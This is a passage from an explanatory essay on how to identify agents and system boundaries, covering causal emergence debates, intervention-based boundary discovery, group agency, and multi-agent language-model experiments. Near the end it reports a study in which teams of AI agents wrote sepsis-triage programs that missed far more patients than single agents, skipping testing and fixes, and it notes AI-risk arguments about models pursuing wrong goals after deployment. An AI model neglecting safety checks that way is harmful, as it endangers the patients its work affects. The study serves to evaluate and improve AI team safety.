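No other example could have turned out differently. Let C be the state that the experimenter sets and E the state that follows, and let G and K be the groups they belong to. Anyone who knows the state also knows the group, so the information in the detailed description splits into three parts:

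I(C;E) = I(G;K) + I(G;E|K) + I(C;E|G).

The first part is the information in the grouped description. The other two are the extra information in the exact states beyond their groups, and neither can be negative. So with matching interventions, grouping can preserve or lose information but never add any, a result known as the data processing inequality. In the four-state system both extra parts are zero, so grouping the states into {1, 2, 3} and {4} loses no information. But if the experimenter sets all four states equally often and groups state 4 with state 1, only 0.08 of the 0.81 bits remain.

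The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. In his example, the first seven of eight states all lead to state 1, and the eighth leads to itself. Weighting the eight states equally gives 0.54 bits, while grouping the first seven together and weighting the two resulting groups equally gives 1 bit. He calls the difference a matter of normalization, since a uniform distribution over the states is not uniform over the groups. He accepts high-level explanations, such as that he scratched his nose because it itched, but denies that they pose any difficulty for the view that everything is made of particles obeying physical laws.

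### Hoel's defence

Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence*, on The Intrinsic Perspective, that matching the interventions would have absurd results. If an experimenter had to set every arrangement of a light switch's atoms equally often, the strength of the connection between the switch and the bulb would depend on how many arrangements count as "up" and how many as "down". If nine times as many counted as "up", a switch that worked perfectly would score 0.47 bits instead of 1.

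This is a good reason not to set all the microstates equally often, but it isn't a reason to use different frequencies for the two descriptions. One can flip the switch up half the time and down half the time, then describe what happened in terms of either the atoms or the switch. The switch description gets 1 bit and, by the theorem, the atomic description gets at least as much. Hoel objects that this treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale. But both descriptions are of the same series of flips, so a comparison between them should use the same frequencies.

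His other example is a macroscale that leaves out one of four components. He says a fair comparison would require the critic to leave it out of the microscale too, which would then no longer be a microscale. That doesn't seem right either, because the critic can hold that component fixed at both scales and still record it in the microscale.

A better reply is that how often an experimenter would naturally try each intervention depends on how the system is described. Doctors testing a cancer treatment randomise patients between treatments, not between arrangements of molecules. Someone who thought only in molecules and tried every arrangement equally often would run a worse experiment. On this reading, a good macroscale helps experimenters choose better experiments, which is a practical and often large advantage.

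Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, tried to show that the result doesn't depend on uniform frequencies. They compared three ways of choosing the frequencies and found faults in two. If one uses the frequencies that occur naturally, a light switch has less influence on its bulb in a house where people seldom touch it. If one treats all possibilities as equal, the Queen of England is as much to blame for your plant's death as the friend who forgot to water it. They prefer the third way, which considers only possibilities close to the actual state.

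Comolatti and Hoel then applied a dozen measures of causation to a system of 16 states, in which two groups of eight always lead to each other. Whichever frequencies they used, every measure was higher for the groups than for the individual states under some conditions, except that overall effective information showed no gain under the natural frequencies. They acknowledge that Aaronson had pointed this out.

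I think the exception matters more than they suggest. In that case, the two scales have matching frequencies and the measure is mutual information, so the theorem rules out a gain. The other measures can rise because they capture something else, such as how reliably a cause produces its effect. Grouping makes causes more reliable by making their effects broader.

Joe Dewhurst (2020) reaches a similar view by another route in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*. Hoel accepts that the microscale fixes everything about the macroscale. Every intervention on a group of states is therefore also an intervention on some particular state, and whatever follows at the higher level also happens at the lower one. So Dewhurst thinks the theory supports only epistemic emergence, in which a higher-level description helps us understand the system better but adds no causal power to it. He does not regard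 this as a failure. He compares Hoel's groupings to Dennett's real patterns and suggests that the theory helps to show which systems are best studied at a higher level.

Hoel wrote in his primer that causal descriptions are "not relative or arbitrary", because we can rank them and one is best. He also conceded that nobody has proved that effective information is the only correct way to rank them. In his later theory he gave up the idea of a single best scale, though he still recommends uniform frequencies at each scale.

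### Averages over unlike states

Even after the frequencies are chosen, a grouping can mislead. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's method sometimes combines states that have quite different effects. Total cholesterol, a familiar example, includes both high-density and low-density lipoproteins, which affect heart disease differently, so "raising total cholesterol" has no definite effect unless we specify which kind increased. Hoel's definition would average evenly over the possibilities, but there is no reason to expect an even mix in nature.

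The damage shows up when one looks further ahead. Suppose a machine is running cool, running hot or broken, with these chances from one hour to the next:

| Now | Next: cool | Next: hot | Next: broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hot | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Effective information is 0.73 bits for the three states. Grouping "cool" and "hot" as "running" raises it to 0.76, the highest value for any grouping, so by the original theory this is the right scale. In the coarse table, a running machine has a 10 per cent chance of breaking in the next hour, the average of 0 for cool and 20 for hot. After ten hours, the coarse table gives a 65 per cent chance that the machine has broken. The detailed table gives 36 per cent, even if the machine was equally likely to start cool or hot. The coarse figure is much too high because a running machine spends most of its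 time cool, when it can't break.

Eberhardt and Lee point out that the order of operations matters in Hoel's theory. Grouping the states and then looking several steps ahead can give a different result from looking ahead first and then grouping. When the results differ, the macroscale partly reflects how often the investigator happened to take measurements. Eberhardt and Lee consider it a basic requirement that both orders give the same result.

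Later work has taken up this requirement. Hoel's 2025 theory keeps only groupings that are dynamically consistent, meaning that they behave over time as the detailed system does. This should exclude the grouping of "cool" with "hot", whose score would otherwise rise under the new measure too. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes versions that also require the macrostates to predict the microstates to a set accuracy. The accuracy requirement brings the choice of scale closer to the predictive criterion, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy is enough.

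That decision depends on the question. Eberhardt and Lee give the example of a penalty kick. Predicting exactly where the ball will hit the net takes a very detailed description of the kick, but a rough one is enough for a goalkeeper who only wants to know whether the ball will go left or right. They suggest choosing the effect of interest first, then looking for the coarsest description of the cause that still gives each intervention a definite result. The person asking chooses the effect, but the way the ball responds to the kick then determines how coarse the description of the cause can be.

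### What holds across frames

Liu and Zhang, whose general theory covers many definitions of emergence, state that any claim of emergence is relative to a way of grouping and to the property the grouping is meant to improve. Choosing the best grouping for that property reduces the dependence on the observer but doesn't remove it, and several groupings may be equally good. Still, the observer doesn't control the result. In one example, they reduce two polygons from 81 corners to nine and compare two measures of symmetry. Both measures improve for the first polygon, but for the second, one improves and the other gets worse. The observer's choices are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the polygons.

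Some of the examples in this section pass the test from the velocity example: something in them stays the same when the frame changes. In the four-state system, whether the macroscale carries more information depends on how often the experimenter sets each state. But the difference between states 1, 2 and 3 has no effect on what happens next, whatever those frequencies are, which is why the two columns of the table agree in every row. An investigator can therefore discover the division between state 4 and the rest. The division between "running" and "broken" is less secure, because any forecast based on it depends on how often the machine runs hot.

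One can test the edge of a system in the same way. In the earlier example of a cracked thermostat, the boundary at the sensor leaked 0.11 bits when the air acted directly on the switch half the time and the room was cold half the time. If the room is cold 99 per cent of the time, the leak falls to about 0.009 bits, which passes a test with a tolerance of 0.01. A thermostat without a crack leaks nothing in any climate. Someone who measured both thermostats only in a cold house might conclude that both had a boundary at the sensor. Measuring them at other temperatures would show which boundary was real.

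An investigator can vary the rest of the frame too, by changing the variables, the time between measurements, the list of goals or the tolerance. If the same boundary keeps appearing, the simplest explanation is that something in the system produces it. If it appears only under one set of choices, those choices probably explain it. Sometimes different frames give stable but different answers, as with the *Tetrahymena* cells whose membranes stayed intact while their informational boundaries disappeared and reappeared. In that case there are two boundaries, and anyone asking about the edge of the cell needs to specify which one they mean.

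Agreement between frames deserves more weight the more the frames differ. Comolatti and Hoel explain the agreement among the dozen measures they tested by noting that nearly all of them combine the same few ingredients, chiefly sufficiency and necessity, so the measures are not independent. Ellery Eells's measure, for example, is sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, and Patricia Cheng's is the same quantity divided by necessity. A boundary has much better support if it appears in a cell's chemistry, in recordings of the cell's behaviour and in the effects of puncturing it than if it appears in twelve formulas built mostly from the same two quantities.

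## What can be concluded about a system that is only partly understood

Investigators can usually observe a system in only some situations, record only some of its variables, and compare only a few of the many possible descriptions of it. Each of these gaps limits what they can conclude.

### Inputs nobody has tried

Shah's objection to the post by jbkjr comes from the debate about AI risk. People who expect a catastrophe think an AI system will do something after deployment that it never did before, and they usually explain this by saying the system is pursuing the wrong goal. But if "pursuing a goal" only means that the intentional stance has predicted the system well so far, its record includes no situations that involved human extinction. Shah asks why anyone should then trust it when it predicts extinction.

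jbkjr replied that one can demand more of the model, by requiring it to predict behaviour in situations unlike those already observed. A model that does this well will probably have to mirror the causes of the behaviour. Building one therefore requires further assumptions, for example about the system's architecture and the kinds of solution its training tends to produce.

jbkjr accepted that the intentional stance alone can't support the case for AI risk. Shah accepted the stance as an account of what people mean by "agent", and agreed with the whole reply. Both think that drawing conclusions about new situations from old ones requires something else, such as evidence about the mechanism. The predictive criterion needs the same support, because it concerns responses to changed inputs and nobody can test every change.

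In the maze with the balloons, a device has four possible moves in each of 24 situations, so it could be following any of 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, fixed rules. Orseau and colleagues list only eight situations that came up during the random walk of 100 steps. Even if someone knew exactly how the device responds in those eight, 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, rules would still be possible.

In all eight situations that came up, the cell ahead was either empty or a wall, so the triangle never faced a balloon. The remaining 4.3 billion rules differ only in what the device does in the 16 missing situations, where a balloon is in front of it. An observer would most want to know this before saying that the device likes or avoids balloons.

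Even the recorded situations can suggest a rule where there is none. The triangle moved at random, but all four times that its last move was up and there was a wall ahead, it went right. Four random moves are all the same one time in 64. The device mixture would still give "right" a probability of 5/8 the next time.

If a device follows a fixed rule, 16 more experiments would identify the rule, since one could put the device in each missing situation once and note its move. That is a small number of experiments for narrowing down 4.3 billion rules, but it is enough only if the device reacts to nothing except its last move and the cell ahead. If it also remembers the move before that, there are 96 situations and about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible rules. If it can react to its whole history, as a lookup table can, the number of situations grows with every step. What can be concluded from the experiments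 therefore depends mostly on the assumption about the mechanism, as jbkjr's reply suggests.

Attributing a goal goes further beyond the evidence than the device mixture does. In a situation that has never come up, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4, which is no better than a random guess. The claim that the triangle is heading for the magenta balloon gives a prediction for every cell of the maze, including cells the triangle has never entered. This is a large part of why goals are useful. But the observed moves support those predictions only if whatever produced the moves will still operate in the new cells.

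### Causes nobody has recorded

An observer can also misjudge situations that have already occurred by failing to record something that matters. Chris Leong, another commenter on jbkjr's post, mentions a metal ball that seems to be an agent because a magnet controls it. Someone who couldn't see the magnet might predict the ball's movements very well by assuming it had goals, but removing the magnet would show that the ball had no goals of its own.

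A hidden common cause can make two systems look like one. Suppose nights are cold or mild with equal probability, and two neighbouring houses independently run their heaters on nine cold nights in ten and one mild night in ten. The heaters match 82 per cent of the time, so each carries 0.32 bits of information about the other. An observer who hadn't recorded the weather might take them for parts of a single heating system. Once the weather is known, the state of one heater doesn't help to predict the state of the other, and switching one off has no effect on its neighbour.

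A hidden common cause can also make one system look like two. In the good thermostat's monthly records, heating and room temperature were almost unrelated. An observer who didn't measure the outdoor temperature could easily conclude that the heater and the room were unconnected, although they belong to the same control loop.

Recording the outdoor temperature would correct both mistakes, but an observer can never be sure of having recorded everything relevant. An intervention can help even when the cause stays hidden, because it overrides whatever normally sets the variable.

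### Finding out what one controls

*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) uses this idea in a method called Interventional Boundary Discovery, which lets a learning program find out which parts of its observations it can influence. The program receives a list of numbers at every step, some of which describe its simulated body, while the rest are distractors that change regardless of what it does.

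A number belongs to the program's "sphere of influence" if setting some action changes how that number is distributed at some later time:

P(number later | do(action = u)) ≠ P(number later), for some value u.

The "do" marks an intervention. If the definition used ordinary conditional probability instead, it would also include numbers that merely share a cause with the actions.

Liu and colleagues prove that such a number can look more controllable than one the program does control. Suppose that floor vibrations with variance 1 disturb a robot's motor commands and also shake a gauge on the wall. The command and the gauge each equal the vibration plus independent noise with variance 0.1, and the arm's movement equals the command plus independent noise with variance 1. If the vibration and noise are Gaussian, the gauge carries about 1.26 bits of information about the command, and the arm only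 0.54. Anyone choosing by mutual information would pick the gauge. If the robot instead draws its commands at random, independently of the vibration, the gauge carries no information about them, while the arm still responds.

The method therefore compares two sets of 80 simulated runs, each 200 steps long. In one set, the program follows a simple wavelike pattern of actions, adjusted slightly to what it observes. In the other, it chooses every action at random. For each number, Liu and colleagues calculate the average size of its changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, since some effects take several steps to appear, and test whether this differs between the two sets. They correct for the number of tests because, with 50 distractors and a 5 per cent chance of error on each, two or three would otherwise pass by chance. The program then learns its task using only the selected numbers.

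Liu and colleagues added 50 distractors to the six real numbers in one of the harder tasks. Some distractors imitated the range and rhythm of the real numbers, and others drifted in step with the run's progress. The score is the return, the total reward in a run.

| Numbers given to the program | Average return |
|---|---|
| All 56 | 12 |
| The six real ones | 925 |
| Those selected by intervention | 929 |
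| Six selected by mutual information with the actions | 12 |
| Six selected by how strongly a learned model's predictions depend on the actions | 5 |
| Six selected by how much they help to infer past actions | 28 |

The last three methods used only observation, although Liu and colleagues specified how many numbers they should select. Intervention worked without that information and matched the program that had the real numbers in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and distractors.

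The return of 28 came from a selection in which two of the six numbers were distractors. Because the method had to choose six numbers, it also left out two real ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall from 929 to the "small leakage" of distractors, but the omission probably did more harm. With 100 distractors, intervention found all the real numbers and included about one distractor on average, and the return was still 907. At least in this task, wrongly excluding part of oneself may do more harm than including a little of the surroundings.

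These distractors shared no hidden cause with the actions, so Liu and colleagues ran a further experiment in which an unobserved process disturbed the actions and also drove 12 extra distractors. They measured accuracy with a score that equals 1 only if a method finds every real number and no distractors. Over three tasks, the score for selection by mutual information fell from 0.92 without the hidden process to 0.40 with it, and the method admitted 8.5 of the 12 extra distractors on average. Part of the fall came from disturbing the actions, which by itself lowered the score to 0.72. Intervention scored 0.93 without the hidden process and 0.95 with it.

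Intervention still reveals only the effects that someone measures. The method measures how much a number changes from step to step, so it can miss an action that raises the number's average without affecting the size of those changes. When Liu and colleagues added six numbers of this kind to the task in the table, the method found none of them. It found all six when it also compared averages.

The program also starts with its action variables already identified and can set them freely, advantages that an outside observer often lacks. The method finds what the program can affect, which may not match the program's own boundary. For example, a robot's sphere of influence would include a ball it can push, even though the ball isn't part of its body.

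### Variables left out of the description

A good high-level description leaves most things out, and leaving something out amounts to claiming that it doesn't matter. For the thermostat with a crack in its case, the description "the switch follows the sensor" leaves out the air that gets in. Testing whether that air matters requires holding the sensor's reading fixed, warming the air around the switch, and checking whether the switch responds.

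In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of how much this matters. They took ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations are not in dispute, and made faulty versions by altering either the system or the explanation. They then tested more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid, some comparing outputs, some information content, and others responses to interventions. Only the causal measures reliably distinguished valid explanations from faulty ones, and only when they included interventions on the variables that the explanation had left out.

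Measures based on observation fail partly because different mechanisms can produce the same observations. Méloux and colleagues propose a measure based on interventions. An investigator sets a variable in the high-level model, makes a corresponding change in the detailed system, translates the detailed result into high-level terms, and checks how far the two results differ. Many detailed states can correspond to one high-level state, so the investigator has to sample several of them. The investigator also disturbs the variables that the high-level model omits, which should make no difference.

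One measure of a description's average error can settle on a stable value after as few as 30 sampled interventions. This is encouraging for anyone studying a large system, but the average can be stable even when the description has rare, serious failures. If a description fails for one intervention in a hundred, 30 random interventions will miss the failure about 74 per cent of the time. It takes 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Some earlier researchers scored a description by its worst error instead of its average, which suits cases where a single failure would be a disaster, but this score can only reflect the errors that testing has found. Even 299 tests provide no evidence about kinds of intervention left out of the sample.

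### Too many descriptions to check

Even complete access to a system may not reveal how it is organised. In a 2017 experiment cited by Méloux and colleagues, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. They could observe all of it, but the methods failed to recover the clear modular organisation its designers had given it.

One obstacle is the number of ways to describe a system by grouping its states. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 5 × 10¹³, according to OEIS's *Bell or exponential numbers*. A computer checking a million groupings a second would finish ten states in about a tenth of a second and twenty in about twenty months. Twenty-five states would take about 147,000 years, and a network of only five on/off genes has 32 states.

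Filling in the transition table also takes many experiments. A system with twenty on/off parts has more than a million states, and an experimenter would have to put the system in each one many times to estimate what follows. Jansma and Hoel took the table as known and assumed no hidden common causes, but they still checked every grouping only for systems of about eight states, and used a search for their networks of 40.

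The usual search is "greedy". It tries every way of merging two groups, keeps the merger with the best score, and repeats. Starting from 40 states, a complete run examines 10,660 groupings, a tiny fraction of the total, so it can miss the best one.

Suppose six states form two separate cycles of three. At each step, the system moves to the next state in its cycle with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. On Hoel's later measure, CP, the six separate states score 0.72. Grouping each cycle into a single state raises the score to 1, the maximum. But merging only two states lowers it, to 0.65 if they are in the same cycle and to 0.56 if they are in different cycles. A search that merges two states at a time and accepts only improvements would therefore stop at the six states and wrongly identify the most detailed description as the best.

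Jansma and Hoel's search would find this grouping because it keeps merging until one group is left, even while the score falls. It also tries several sequences of mergers, in case the most promising first merger doesn't lead to a good grouping. Neither precaution guarantees that the search will find such a grouping in a larger system.

Griebenow, Klein and Hoel (2019), in *Finding the right scale of a network*, compared three kinds of search on networks grown by adding one node at a time, using effective information as the score. The first, a greedy search, accepts only mergers that raise the score. The second adjusts the groups gradually from a random starting point, so its answer can vary between runs. The third, a spectral method, uses the eigenvectors of the transition table to judge which nodes behave alike, then groups them.

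In networks of 150 nodes, the spectral method was several orders of magnitude faster than the others. All the searches were fast when a network's best description was either very detailed or very coarse, but the greedy and gradual searches took much longer when the best scale lay in between. This is a problem for anyone looking for agents, since a cell in a body or a person in a firm is an intermediate unit.

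The greedy and spectral searches found similar amounts of causal emergence, which is some reason to trust both. But nobody can check every grouping of 150 nodes, so Griebenow and colleagues could compare the searches only with one another, not with the true optimum. The review *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* warns that the spectral method often gets stuck on a grouping that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. One could test the searches on large networks built to have a known best scale, as Jansma and Hoel's cycles do.

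Measures that compare a whole with its parts do not require a search through groupings, but they may need correcting for information that the parts share. The simple score for the schools of fish was about zero until Sas and colleagues made this correction. Their first correction requires one extra quantity, the information common to all ten fish. The full correction considers every group of two or more, which makes 1,013 groups for ten fish and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 electrodes on a brain. Researchers with large systems must therefore settle for a partial correction, and must also choose among several definitions of shared information.

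A failed search for higher-level organisation is weak evidence that a system has none. A successful search is more informative, because anyone can recalculate the score of the grouping it finds. Success shows that the grouping is a better description than the detailed one by the chosen measure, but not that it is the best.

### Stating what the evidence covers

Someone who attributes a mind to a partly understood system should say which inputs they tested, which variables they recorded, which rival descriptions they compared, and over what range they expect their predictions to hold.

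The odds are 940 to one that the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon is an agent, but a fuller statement of this result would include the evidence and the candidates compared. The triangle made one journey through one maze, with the balloons in fixed places. The observer recorded its moves and surroundings but nothing inside it. The comparison was between four possible goals and devices that react only to the last move and the cell ahead, and it included no device that replays a fixed list of moves. The odds hold among those candidates and give no reason to expect that the triangle would follow the balloon to another corner.

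The range is the hardest part to justify, because it concerns cases nobody has observed. Moving the balloon a few times would extend the range a little. If someone read the program that controls the triangle and found that it looks up the balloon's position before every move, that could extend the range to mazes nobody has built yet, provided the program stays the same and its map is accurate.

How much of this work is worth doing depends on what the prediction is for. The record of the triangle's past journeys is enough for someone who only wants to know where it will go next in the same maze. Anyone who plans to put it in a new maze, where a wrong turn would have serious consequences, should test it with the balloons moved and find out how it chooses its moves.

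## Applying the criteria to groups, teams of AI agents and language models

When harvester ants find a good patch of seeds, the ones carrying food home leave a scent trail that draws more ants to the patch. If someone moves the seeds, the old trail fades and the colony finds the new patch. Each ant follows a few simple rules, and none directs the others.

An observer can predict much of this by treating the colony as one agent that wants seeds and knows roughly where they are. For a single ant, the device description "if there is a trail, follow it" probably predicts as well as any goal. The predictive criterion could therefore count the colony as a mind but not the ants. It can count both a company and the people in it as minds. Assuming that the company wants profit helps to predict its prices, and assuming that the manager who sets those prices wants a promotion helps to predict what she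 will say in a meeting.

Kenton and colleagues' definition may separate the colony from the company. Suppose someone put a trap at the end of every strong trail. If the ants kept following the trails, the colony would be reacting by a fixed rule that only evolution could change. A company whose discounts began to drive customers away would probably stop offering them, even if its clerks only followed instructions throughout. In that case the company would adapt, but the clerks, in that role, would not. A statistical boundary can't be used to choose between the levels, since an ant and its colony could each have a Markov blanket.

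### Do groups act, or only their members?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can hold beliefs that don't simply copy those of its members. Suppose three directors have agreed to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

| | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
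| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's own views are consistent, so a board that wants consistent views can't follow the majority on every question. It might vote only on the two reasons, whether the product is safe and whether it is profitable, and accept whatever follows. The company then launches the product although two of its three directors are against it. Someone who predicted the decision from what most directors think about launching would get it wrong, but would get it right by treating the company as one agent that believes the product is safe and profitable.

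Someone who knew all the directors' answers and the voting rule would get it right too, so the company's belief still depends entirely on its members. List and Pettit accept this, but argue that the company's belief doesn't depend only on what the members think about that one question.

A critic can reply that only the members ever do anything. Kramer's *What it might be like to be a group agent* describes the general form of this argument, which comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If physical events already cause a person's movements, a separate mental cause seems redundant. Likewise, if votes, emails and signatures by particular people cause the launch, the company seems redundant as a cause. But this reasoning would also rule out the directors as causes, since their neurons already cause their movements. Kramer notes that people still say a baseball broke a window, rather than saying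 the ball's particles did.

Dennett's example of the stockbroker suggests a more useful test, which is whether modelling a group as an agent captures patterns that modelling its members does not. If a company raises its prices when its costs rise, it would probably have done the same under a different pricing manager. Someone who modelled only the present manager would miss this. In a firm where the founder decides everything, a model of the founder predicts just as well as a model of the firm, so there is little reason to treat the firm as a separate agent.

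Integrated information counts against treating groups as single systems. List himself has argued that most groups would have a low Φ, because much of the information processing happens inside individual people, and because a board would still function much as before if a random process replaced part of it. Kramer imagines replacing one of nine directors with a machine that votes at random. If the other directors vote independently and with even odds, the machine would change only about 14 per cent of majority decisions. List was arguing about consciousness, and Kramer thinks groups could in principle be much more integrated than this. But Tononi's theory keeps only the level with the highest Φ, so if List is right, the boundaries would fall around the individual directors, not the board. A company can therefore meet the criteria of predictability and adaptation for being an agent without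 being organised as a single system.

### Ten guessers who cannot talk to each other

Researchers can run the same group of language models hundreds of times and change one thing about its members. Riedl (2025) did this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to test whether such groups are more than collections of individuals.

In each group, ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 propose whole numbers that have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others guess. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 600 and everyone guesses 70, for a total of 700. Told that the total is too high, ten identical agents might all drop to 50, for a total of 500, which is too low, and then all go back up. They would do better if some changed their guesses a lot and others hardly at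 all.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first explained only the game. The second also gave every agent a persona, with a name, occupation, personality and values. The third kept the personas and also told each agent to think about what the other agents might do and how its own actions might affect the group.

One test uses Ψ, the score Rosas and colleagues proposed, with the group's error (the total minus the target) as the collective feature and the agents' guesses as the parts. A second test checks whether two agents' guesses together predict their joint future in a way that neither does alone. A third takes three agents at a time and measures how much information their guesses carry about the group's next error, which Riedl calls I₃. Subtracting the information carried by the best pair among the three gives G₃, the amount the third agent adds. To keep the estimates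 manageable, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into two bins. He then compared the scores with those from data in which he had shuffled the agents' identities or the timing of their guesses.

In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Prompt | Ψ | I₃ | G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | Positive (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | About zero (p = 0.97) | Slightly positive (p = 0.026) |
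| With personas | Positive (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | About zero (p = 0.85) | About zero |
| With personas and the instruction | Positive (p = 0.02) | Positive (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) | About zero |

Pairs also showed synergy under all three prompts. The agents differed from one another more consistently with personas, and most consistently with both personas and the instruction. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn an aggregate into an integrated collective. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the experiment as a model for checking the common claim that a team of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts.

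Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a significant Ψ individually, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The evidence therefore comes from pooling hundreds of groups and doesn't identify any one group as a collective. Evidence of a positive Ψ was weakest in the groups with the instruction, perhaps partly because Ψ subtracts shared information repeatedly, as it did for the schools of fish. The instruction clearly produced alignment. The agents' guesses began to carry information about the group's next error, but a third agent added nothing to the information from the best pair.

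All these results come from one game, in which the groups' success did not differ significantly between prompts. Neither synergy nor shared information predicted success by itself. Groups that had both did better, with each strengthening the effect of the other by about 27 per cent on the scale Riedl used (p = 0.014). Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

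The ten agents affect one another only through the program that adds up their guesses and announces the result, so any collective they form must include that program. This is an inference from the design. Riedl's measures don't test it, or whether the group has a goal. The agents' instructions supplied one, and Riedl warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition.

### Predicting a team from one of its members

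If a model of one member predicted what the whole team does, the team would not need a separate model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Aligning AI Teams*, although they were studying whether teams act as safely as single agents. They gave the same job to one agent and to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a comparison ran on the same language model. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Anthropic models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

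In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to give up.

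With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. So the behaviour of one agent didn't predict the team's, and the size of the gap on one job didn't predict its size on the other.

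Another language model then read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it was only 4 points among runs that were alike in these three respects. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that they caused the gap. In the news task, the behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap.

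Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, and adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

Describing the members in their roles, where each agent keeps to its own task and none is assigned the whole, predicts both the original team's failure and the large improvement from appointing a safety lead. Describing the team as a single agent that cares more about cost than about patients predicts its programs fairly well, but gives no reason to expect that improvement. The study therefore doesn't show that the team has a mind of its own, though it does show that an agent's behavior when working alone is a poor guide to its behavior in a team of nine.

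### What is the agent in a language model system?

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant where to go on holiday, and it recommends Lisbon. At least six things could be the agent that made the recommendation:

- the weights, which are the numbers that training fixed and that all conversations with the model share
- the hardware running the model at that moment
- this one conversation
- the character that the model portrays, such as a helpful assistant
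- the model together with its tools and stored memories
- the process that trained it

Other lists differ a little. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) includes the collective of all running instances and the lineage of successive models. *The Artificial Self* argues that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent places to draw the boundary.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) chooses something close to the conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him discuss how well these terms fit its behaviour without deciding whether it has real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report his reasons for rejecting some of the other candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. He rejects the weights because they define an abstract function that stays the same during a conversation and produces wildly different behaviour in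 different conversations. He rejects the hardware because one chip can serve many conversations at once, and different data centres may handle successive replies in the same conversation.

A service can also switch models mid-conversation. Chalmers therefore identifies the agent with a thread, a series of model runs, each continuing the conversation from the last. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes his comparison of the thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from click to click although no single computer contains it. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) criticizes this account for focusing on the mechanics and neglecting what the interaction is like.

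The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that only the text lasts through a conversation with a chatbot. He argues that if ten data centres handle ten replies, the user's lasting companion is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, answer him with Dennett's account of real patterns and compare a chatbot's character with two other cases.

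The first is a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen. An observer can predict the queen's moves from the queen's desires, but Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about the queen predict them equally well. They also predict what happens when the players stop to argue about the rules. Treating the queen as a further mind therefore doesn't improve the predictions, so she doesn't count as one. The second is Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who separately tried to predict Wilson from "his" beliefs would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could show either of them to be wrong.

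Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character differs from both Wilson and the queen. Its replies can correct people's predictions about it, whereas Wilson never replies. They also think there is no Roberta behind the character, because the underlying model has no unified psychology apart from the characters it produces. This second claim is the weakest part of the argument, since it relies on early evidence about how models behave outside ordinary conversations. If researchers found that a model keeps stable goals whichever character it portrays, the model would be like Roberta and the character like the queen.

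*Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires predicts the behavior of language models well, but treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates. A supporter of the predictive criterion can't accept both claims, because on that criterion reliable prediction is enough for something to be a real agent.

The other criteria favour different candidates. In the table, entries with a name are conclusions from a published source, and the rest are inferences.

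| Candidate | Adapts when consequences change? | Has a statistical boundary? | Organised as one system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not after training stops (Kenton and colleagues) | No, since they no longer vary | Not until something runs them |
| Hardware | No more than the weights do | Around each conversation, not the chip | No, since its conversations are separate |
| One conversation | Only if the transcript is part of its policy | Yes, at the text going in and out | Yes (Beckmann and Butlin) |
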